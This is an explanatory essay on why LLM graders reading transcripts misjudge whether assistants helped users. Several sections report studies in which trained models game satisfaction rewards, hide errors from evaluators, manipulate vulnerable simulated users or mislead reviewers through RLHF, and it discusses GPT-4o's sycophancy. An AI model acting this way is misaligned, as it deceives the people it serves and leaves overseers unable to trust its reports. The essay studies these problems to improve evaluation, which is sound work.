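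A conversation can seem good even when the agent gets nothing done. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 12 different settings, four of which severely limited the length of its replies or the number of steps it could take. One of these stopped the conversation after six steps, and the agent completed none of its tasks. Readers still gave it an average of 4.64 out of 7, almost as high as the best average for any setting, 4.67. Each message read like progress, and the readers couldn't see that the agent never acted.

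In a few cases, the visible text contained enough evidence to catch the failure. The study also used mathematics tutoring conversations with human ratings. In one, the problem is how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly works out that one player makes 30 passes, then congratulates the student on a total of 165, when the correct total is 330. The conversation got 10 out of 10 for satisfaction, but a grader that checked the arithmetic gave it 1 out of 7.

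All the customers in the shop and airline tests were simulated, so the exact rates may not hold for real ones. When a different model played the customers in a set of shop tasks, the share of shopper-approved conversations in which the agent had failed rose from 52.9% to 69.8%, partly because agents failed more often with those customers. A real customer might question a vague confirmation or check the order page before saying thanks. She might also discover the mistake only when the wrong shirt arrives, after the transcript has ended.

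### Ranking assistants

Averages over many conversations were far more reliable than single scores. The supervisor's ranking of the 25 agents nearly matched their ranking by tasks completed, with a correlation of 0.94. A grader that often misjudges individual conversations can therefore still help a developer identify which assistants are much better than others, provided the grader has evidence of what the assistants did.

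The agents differed a great deal, though, completing between 28% and 87% of their tasks. Among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the supervisor preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, with a plausible range of 12% to 50%. For pairs further apart, it did so less than 1% of the time. Close pairs matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a small update. Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to chance, since a gap of a few points between two agents could disappear with a new set of tasks.

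Averaging the scores of four models from two companies was no more accurate on the close pairs than using the best single grader, because the four tended to make the same mistakes. Both methods got 27 of the 87 pairs wrong. Leaving pairs unranked when their scores were too close to call reduced the error rate among the rest to 14.8%, but this excluded at least half of the close pairs.

The assistant's style may account for some of the shared mistakes. Two of the graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, put OpenAI's three agents in the top three places, although those agents came third, seventh and ninth by tasks completed. The customer's temperament also affected the scores. Agents completed 38% of tasks for both anxious and sceptical customers, but the shopper's average satisfaction ratings for these two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. An update could look like an improvement only because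 the customers who tried it were easier to please.

### When users sound sure

Getting an answer can make people more confident even if the answer is wrong. Some users end a conversation by writing that they finally understand, or that they now know what to do. A grader might reasonably take this as evidence that they learned something, though they may only have become more confident.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions and a model that would almost always produce wrong advice, so that following it would show up as errors.

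In the second study, which had 812 participants, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 29.6. Among people who could ask the AI, 10% of answers were correct, but average confidence was 75.9. They declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 17% for people without AI. A grader reading what these people wrote would have found much more certainty and almost no admissions of ignorance in the group that got fewer answers right.

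Financial incentives made only a partial difference. When participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with access to the AI asked it slightly less often. They got 17% right, compared with 33% for those without access, but their confidence was still 73.5, about twice that of the group without AI.

The researchers made sure that the advice was bad, so these results don't show that AI advice usually makes people less accurate. Newer models often answered most of the questions correctly. With good advice, accuracy and confidence would presumably rise together. The experiment shows that a user's confidence can rise sharply whether or not the advice is right, so a grader can't use confidence to tell good advice from bad. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied how accurate the AI was and also found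 lower accuracy and higher confidence when it was wrong.

Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer to a problem and then its explanation. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, which was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose over the course of the task. A rubric that rewards clear explanations may therefore reward an assistant for making users more confident but no more accurate.

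### Training on thanks

A weak cue can still be useful if nobody tries to influence it. Suppose an assistant helps half of its users, and 80% of the users it helps say thanks, as do 20% of those it doesn't help. A grader scores each conversation 1 if it ends with thanks and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.5, and 80% of the users who say thanks were helped.

The developer now uses this score as a reward. The assistant learns to sound warmer, to announce that the problem is solved, and to finish with a line that invites thanks. After training, it still helps only half of its users, but 90% of the users it helps say thanks, and so do 70% of the users it doesn't.

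| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Users helped | 50% | 50% |
| Helped users who say thanks | 80% | 90% |
| Unhelped users who say thanks | 20% | 70% |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that a thankful user was helped | 80% | 56% |
| AUC of thanks as a sign of help | 0.8 | 0.6 |

To see where the numbers come from, let h be the share of users the assistant helps, a the share of those users who say thanks, and b the share of the others who do. Then:

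average score = h·a + (1 − h)·b

chance that a thankful user was helped = h·a / [h·a + (1 − h)·b]

After training, the average score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, and the chance that a thankful user was helped is 0.45 / 0.8, or about 56%. A developer who assumed that a was still 80% and b still 20%, as before training, would conclude that every user was helped, because those rates can't otherwise produce a score of 0.8. In fact, only half the users were helped.

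Training can raise the score by increasing h, a or b, and nothing in the reward favours h. At the start, helping another 10 users in every 100 would add 0.06 to the score. Getting thanks from another 12% of the unhelped users would add just as much, and a friendlier closing line may be easier to learn than better advice. As more of the unhelped users give thanks, the reward for helping shrinks. By the end of training, helping another 10 users in every 100 would add only 0.02.

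Rewarding an assistant for users' thanks will make it more helpful if helping people is the only way it can get them. Real training probably makes it both more helpful and better at getting thanks in other ways, and the developer can't tell from the score alone how much of each has happened. To find out, the developer would have to check how a sample of users fared, and repeat the check after each round of training, because the training may have changed how reliably thanks indicate help.

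Correcting the score once is unlikely to be enough. The Amazon researchers tried to correct their grader by adjusting for the customer's temperament. This raised the score's correlation with actual success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to make the adjustment, but the correlation was only 0.68 for kinds of customer left out of that data. The researchers warn against training on satisfaction scores, though they did not test this by training an agent.

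### Hidden failures in training

Lang and colleagues showed that feedback from people with a partial view can be ambiguous. They also proved that if a developer treats this feedback as though the evaluators had seen everything, then under certain conditions training on it produces one or both of two faults.

One such failure is deceptive inflation, which means making the result look better than it is. In the paper's example, an AI agent gets an error while installing software. It can leave the error message visible or send it somewhere the evaluator won't look. An evaluator will prefer the clean log, so training rewards hiding the error. A conversational assistant has much the same fault when it gets thanks from users it didn't help.

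The other fault is overjustification, where the assistant makes its response worse by trying to show how good its work is. Instead of just writing the resignation letter, an assistant might add three paragraphs about how carefully it had weighed the woman's situation. She would have to spend time reading them, but they might impress the grader.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who read a random sample of those transcripts would mostly have seen good behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad replies during training helped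 in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Training on human approval made the model better at convincing the evaluators, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a long text and by 18% for programming problems. The evaluators had all the evidence in principle, but they didn't have time to check it. A grader that reads faster might have caught more of these errors, but faster reading doesn't help with failures that leave no trace in the transcript.

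The models in both experiments are now old, and the experiments made the reward easier to exploit than a careful developer would. But GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 suggests that something similar can happen in a commercial product, even if user ratings were only one of several causes.

Later work has found a milder conflict between satisfaction and truth in models without extra training. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested three models in 9,000 restaurant and hotel conversations with simulated users. In some, the researchers told the assistant to adapt to the personality the user showed in the conversation. Graders thought the user would be more satisfied with the adapting assistant in 60% of comparisons, and with the ordinary one in 35%.

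The adapting assistant scored slightly lower on average for truthfulness, at 4.61 out of 5 compared with 4.71. The drop was larger when the researchers told the assistant what kind of person the user was. With outgoing users, for example, the score fell from 4.52 to 3.93 because the assistant made more claims that its search results didn't support. The assistant that adapted to what it saw in the conversation did meet users' requirements slightly better, so adapting wasn't just flattery. But a reward based only on satisfaction would have favoured both adapting versions despite their unsupported claims.

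The simulated users in this study were told to end with a fixed phrase of thanks, so the researchers told the graders not to treat it as a sign of satisfaction. When people compared 175 of the conversation pairs, they agreed with the graders 59% of the time and with one another 47% of the time. People called 22% of the comparisons ties, while the two graders called ties in 7.4% and 0.6% of pairs. A grader that almost always picks a winner gives training a clear signal even when human readers can't tell which conversation was better.

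### Simulated hindsight

Evaluators might be harder to fool if they could see what happened after the conversation. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating them. A model writes a plausible account of what happens next, and the evaluator reads it before rating the assistant. In tests on shopping, restaurant and online course advice, assistants trained on these ratings served users' interests better than assistants trained on immediate ratings.

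Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that a camera is waterproof when it isn't. The customer is pleased and, if asked right away, would rate the conversation highly. If the simulation continues until she takes the camera swimming, she will give a low rating, and training on that rating will discourage the lie.

This works only if the simulator has the information that the camera isn't waterproof. If it can look up the shop's product data, it adds a fact that wasn't in the conversation. If it has only the transcript and its general knowledge, it might treat the assistant's claim as true and describe a swim that goes well. Simulating events can't add information about a particular user beyond what the simulator already had, just as rereading a transcript can't.

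Simulation can still help a grader make better use of the information it has. Writing out the next three weeks directs the grader's attention to rent, notice periods and job applications, and away from how friendly the assistant was, which makes substitution less likely. Liang and colleagues also argue that the method can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world, because the grader no longer relies on expectations shaped by the assistant's reply.

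The two women who sent identical messages would get the same range of simulated futures, although one had a job offer and the other had a month's rent. Simulation could still help a developer choose a reply that suits most people who might send the message. If some of the simulated women were hiding a written warning, for instance, their futures would show why the letter should come with a suggestion to deal with the warning first. But if the simulator made warnings too rare, the letter alone would look better, so the developer still has to check how common warnings really are.

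Simulated people may also cope better than real ones. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real participants did. A simulator with the same tendency would predict too often that users understand the advice, follow it and do well. Training could make this worse by favouring replies that lead the simulator to predict good outcomes. One such reply could be a confident promise that resigning will keep the woman's record clean. To check for this, a developer would need to contact a random sample of real users and compare their outcomes with the simulator's predictions.

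## Judgments that the text does support

A grader can tell from the transcript whether the assistant asked the woman about her savings before writing the letter, but not whether the letter improved her life. Most questions a developer might ask a grader fall somewhere between these two, and it helps to sort them by what answering them would require.

### Four classes of judgment

| Class | What the answer depends on | In the resignation case | Elsewhere |
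|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the text | The transcript and public knowledge | Did the assistant ask about savings before it drafted the letter? | Does the code in the reply calculate the total correctly? |
| Settled given the user's account | The same, if what the user wrote is true | Was it reasonable to help her leave, if her manager behaves as she describes? | Does the meal plan suit a user who says he has no allergies? |
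| Estimable for a group | Data on how many similar users fared | What share of users who get such a letter hand it in within a month? | How much does a tutoring assistant change exam marks on average? |
| Not answerable | One person's life both with and without the conversation | Is this woman's life better because of the conversation? | Would this student have failed without the tutor? |

A grader can use the transcript to check whether a response follows the user's instructions and gets the facts right. Suppose the woman asks for a letter of under 150 words that doesn't mention her manager, and writes that she will give four weeks' notice on 3 March. The grader can count the words, look for the manager's name, and check that the letter gives 31 March as her last day. It can also check any claim the assistant makes about employment law.

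Questions about groups need follow-up data, which no transcript contains, and even a follow-up can't answer the last question in the table.

A small change in a reply can affect whether a grader can judge it from the transcript alone. If the assistant tells an adult to take 12 grams of paracetamol a day, three times the usual maximum, the grader can tell that the dose is dangerous. If it suggests an ordinary dose of ibuprofen, the safety of that advice depends on whether the user has a stomach ulcer or kidney disease. If the user has said that they have neither, the grader can judge the advice on the assumption that this is true.

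When developers can't tell from a transcript whether the conversation helped the user, they can often ask a question they can answer, such as whether the assistant found out enough to give advice. This question is still a substitute, but the developers have chosen it openly and can test it against outcomes.

### Why faults are easier to establish

A single fault can make a reply bad, and that fault may be visible in the text. Advice to take 12 grams of paracetamol, for example, is bad for anyone who might have asked. A reply is good for the user only if it gets everything that matters right, which includes suiting circumstances she never mentioned. A resignation letter that suits everyone who might ask for one is much harder to write, since some of those people have no savings and others are hiding a written warning.

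But a dangerous reply can do no harm. The user might find the dose odd, read the packet, and take two tablets instead. She might even be better off if she also noticed from the packet that her cold remedy contains paracetamol and that she had been doubling her dose for days. Harm, like benefit, depends on what she did and what she would otherwise have done, so the transcript is no better at establishing one than the other. The asymmetry between harm and good applies only to the quality of the reply.

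It still matters for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effect on a user is −50 if she follows the dose and 0 if she ignores it, apart from rare lucky cases like the one with the cold remedy. The grader can't tell which happened, but neither is a gain, and that is reason enough to penalise the reply. With the resignation letter, the grader can't tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

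A transcript can sometimes show that a response helped the user rather than harmed them. An accurate translation of a menu will hardly ever leave anyone worse off, and if the transcript includes tool calls, a grader can see that a failing test now passes. A transcript rarely supports the same judgment about advice on a job or a marriage.

If a developer grades replies only for visible faults, an assistant can score well by saying very little. When a woman asks for a resignation letter, the reply "This is a personal decision, and you may want to talk to someone you trust" contains no false claim or dangerous advice, but it doesn't give her the letter. The rubric also has to list what the reply must do, such as write the letter and ask whether she has another job to go to.

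### Describing the reply and nothing else

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) presents a grading scheme that relies only on what the text shows. The study used 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people seeking advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the roughly 9,000 replies.

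The graders' instructions were to describe what a reply does, whether or not it was the right thing to say, and to "never infer intent, history, or unseen context." For each of nine behaviours, the grader decided whether the reply contained it, rated its strength from 1 to 4 if so, and cited the evidence. The behaviours fell into three groups: soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see what happened), and endorsing (agreeing with the user about who is to blame or why people acted as they did).

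If the assistant told the woman "your manager clearly doesn't respect you", this would count as endorsement. The grader can mark it without knowing what the manager thinks, because the assistant doesn't know either and has stated a guess as fact.

Replies written as a friend or a therapist were more soothing than ordinary replies. Friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less, while therapist replies did the reverse. These differences were modest, with endorsement scores 0.21 standard deviations above ordinary replies for the friend and 0.10 below for the therapist.

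To check the graders, two clinically trained annotators rated 60 replies without seeing the models' scores. Chi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Each model's kappa with the annotators' average rating was between 0.63 and 0.72 for all three groups of behaviour. On endorsement, the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.40, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.64, so their ratings are an uncertain standard for judging the graders there.

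People without clinical training found endorsement hard to spot. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to look for the same behaviours. By majority vote, the adults caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had marked. They also rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who asked only how helpful the replies seemed would have missed the difference between the friend and the therapist.

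A flaw in the instructions may have inflated the counts. For one kind of endorsement, the lowest level on the scale means no endorsement, but the sample answer marks a reply at that level as containing the behaviour. Some replies that only repeated the user's view may therefore have been counted as endorsing it.

The study also didn't follow up with anyone, so it can't show that endorsement harms people. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be the right response to someone who really has been treated unfairly. Their graders can measure how often an assistant takes the user's side, but a developer still has to decide what rate is too high.

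### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study. They used models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

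A transcript seldom shows a person's values. The researchers therefore graded conversations mainly on their potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. Confirming a user's delusion counts as severe potential for a false belief, whether or not she goes on to believe it. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest.

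Severe potential for false beliefs was more common than any other severe kind, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who wrote "it wasn't me" and regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had acquired false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgments, but they don't take this as evidence that none occurred.

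The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who come to regret something may never return to say so, and others never realise that anything went wrong. But false alarms could inflate the figures. If the grader wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The researchers looked for actual harm only in conversations already flagged for moderate or severe potential, which should make false alarms rarer but doesn't rule them out.

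The check on the grader was also lenient. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would have come within one level of every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They also graded each conversation separately, although they note that telling whether a user acted on advice often requires seeing several of her conversations.

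A grader that measures satisfaction would count some signs of harm as success. The researchers report that users who had adopted a false belief made remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was below average where users had acted against their values, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

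Rewarding the replies that people prefer may not discourage disempowering ones. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score how helpful, honest and harmless replies are, using 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Picking the replies that this model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. The prompts were deliberately extreme, so the result may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

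### Visible faults that graders miss

Graders can also get questions wrong when the text contains the answer. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The company that runs it tests it with generated conversations, which a language model grades and an automatic gate passes or fails. In one batch, the automatic system caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. With so few problems, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed every conversation, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

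The two catches may have come from a separate log of low scores, although the paper credits them to the gate. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations, and the numbering suggests that those 100 include the smaller batch.

In one test, a customer asks what is in her cart, says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A careful assistant would first check whether the order contains dairy. A grader could identify this problem from the conversation, but the one in this test recorded it under "brand voice".

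The grader's form had no heading for suspected bugs, only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. The grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 test conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, and the grader filed 113 of them under brand voice. The pass/fail gate did not use the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules.

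Much of the failure therefore came from the form and the software around the grader, which a developer can fix. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding headings to the form for safety and for keeping track of the order, and connecting those headings to the gate. They predict that headings alone won't catch many more of the faults that develop over several messages, because the grader would need to compare the cart before and after each step to find them. They have not tested either change.

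People also miss visible defects. When two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The reviewers' count of 23 defects may therefore be too low.

A grader may also lack the knowledge needed to judge an answer. Krumdick and colleagues studied this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using a new set of finance questions and 1,200 responses that people had labelled. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, models graded poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a good answer written by a person made their grades agree much more closely with human ones.

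*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a similar problem with the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Models taking the exam averaged under 40% for substantive accuracy, and the marks a model gave differed substantially from those of human examiners.

Public knowledge can settle a question even if a particular grader doesn't have that knowledge. A developer can deal with this by giving the grader a reference answer or a search tool, or by using a stronger model as the grader.

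### Reporting what the grader doesn't know

If a grader gives the assistant 4 out of 5 for helping the woman leave, the developer can't see what the grader assumed about her. A conditional verdict shows the assumption, as in "good advice if her account is accurate and she can live for three months without a salary". The developer can then ask a sample of similar users about their savings. The condition has to be specific enough to check, because "good advice if it suits her circumstances" would be true of almost any reply.

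When the missing fact could change the size of the benefit, the grader can report a range. In the earlier example, the letter's benefit was 1 for a woman with no warning and −2 for one hiding a warning, so the grader would report a benefit between −2 and 1. The width of the range shows how much the warning matters.

However, ranges can obscure an easy comparison. Suppose a second letter is identical except that it gets her notice period wrong, which makes it worse for her by 0.5 whether or not she has a warning. The correct letter is better in both situations, even though the second letter's range of −2.5 to 0.5 overlaps with the correct letter's range. A grader comparing two replies should therefore compare them situation by situation before reporting any ranges.

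Sometimes the right answer is "cannot tell" rather than a middle score. A 3 out of 5 for "did the user understand the advice?" could mean that the user understood half of it or never wrote back. Suppose a grader reads 100 conversations and answers yes for 60, no for 10 and "cannot tell" for 30. If the yes and no answers are right, between 60% and 90% of the users understood. A developer who dropped the 30 would report 86%, assuming that those users understood as often as the others.

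If graders can answer "cannot tell" and those conversations earn neither a reward nor a penalty, an assistant in training can avoid low scores by leaving the grader uninformed. For example, it might learn not to ask about a user's savings, because the answer could show that its advice was unsuitable. To prevent this, the developer can separately score whether the assistant asked.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the context is insufficient, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. Whether the woman was helped is uncertain for both reasons. Learning about her savings would settle only part of the question, because "helped" would still be poorly defined.

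A single score can hide the fact that people are applying different standards. In one Thai bar exam case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same answer marks of 1, 7 and 8. The candidate had reached an acceptable conclusion without naming the decisive legal provision. One examiner gave minimal credit because of this, while another accepted that the provision was implicit. Three model graders gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6, which is close to the human average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7. It would have been more informative to report a mark of about 7 if the provision can be implicit and 1 if the candidate has to name it.

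Developers check a grader against the judgments of human raters. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting those raters select every option they find reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one, or adding a "maybe" for cases where both "yes" and "no" are defensible.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply is too blunt. Thirty think that only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think that only "no" is, and 40 find both reasonable. If the 40 have to choose, the share of the group calling the reply too blunt could be anywhere from 30% (if they all say "no") to 70% (if they all say "yes"), even though the group's opinions are the same. A grader that matches those opinions but chooses differently when both answers are reasonable would seem to disagree with people, and a developer might reject it in favour of a worse one.

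*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the published version of their study, extends the experiments beyond toxic language. According to a summary on daily.dev, the experiments covered nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks, and choosing graders by the usual forced-choice measures again yielded inferior ones.

One can also train a grader to predict the whole spread of human ratings, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) does. The main obstacle is that most existing datasets have only one human rating per item.

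### When averages are enough

The strongest argument for grading transcripts is that developers rarely need to know whether one particular user was helped. They usually want to know which of two assistants is better, and for that they need only averages. If a grade equals the user's benefit plus some error, then:

difference in average grades = difference in average benefit + difference in average error

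If the developer assigns users to the two assistants at random, similar numbers of each assistant's users will have savings, hide warnings or ignore the advice. Even large errors from not knowing these facts can then cancel out. If the errors average zero for both assistants and have a standard deviation of about 3, then with 10,000 conversations for each assistant, the difference in average grades would typically be off by only about 0.04, so the grader could misjudge most users and still identify the better assistant.

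In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 used a scale from 0 to 2 to grade answers from an assistant that helps students with policy questions, and it could see the source passages. When it graded whether the answers stuck to those passages, its agreement with humans on individual answers was only moderate (a kappa of 0.40), but its errors mostly canceled out, giving an average of 1.67 compared with the human average of 1.63. Its errors canceled less when it graded whether the answers were correct, where its average was 1.44 and the human average was 1.24.

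If a grader overrates both assistants by 0.2, the comparison between them is unaffected. The comparison is biased if the grader overrates only answers that sound confident and one assistant sounds more confident than the other. Grading more conversations would then make the result more precise but not more accurate. This may partly explain why the supervisor in the Amazon study ranked 25 agents well overall but often got close pairs wrong.

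A grader's errors also don't cancel out when the grader finds one assistant's faults more easily than the other's. This can happen even if the grader never flags a fault that isn't there, for example when assistant A makes mistakes that are visible in a single reply and assistant B loses track of what the user said earlier.

| | Conversations with a fault | Share of those the grader catches | Conversations flagged |
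|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Assistant B | 30% | 20% | 6% |

B has more faults but appears to have far fewer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns more generally that estimates can be biased when a grader is more accurate on some kinds of output than on others.

A developer who knows how often the grader errs can correct for this. Zhang and colleagues describe a formula that epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Let p be the share of conversations that the grader flags, s the share of faulty conversations that it catches, and c the share of sound conversations that it passes. Then:

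estimated share with a fault = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, c is 1, so the formula gives 0.16 / 0.8 = 20% for A and 0.06 / 0.2 = 30% for B. Using a single value of s for both assistants would leave them in the wrong order. If a grader flags nothing, as the coffee company's gate did, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, no matter how many faults there are.

People have to check a sample of conversations by hand to find s and c, and repeat this when the assistant changes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no method of correcting the grader's biases can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available grader.

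People can label errors such as a wrong sum or a missed allergy in a transcript, and a developer can use those labels to correct a grader. To correct the grader's estimates of benefit, the developer needs outcomes measured across whole groups of users instead.
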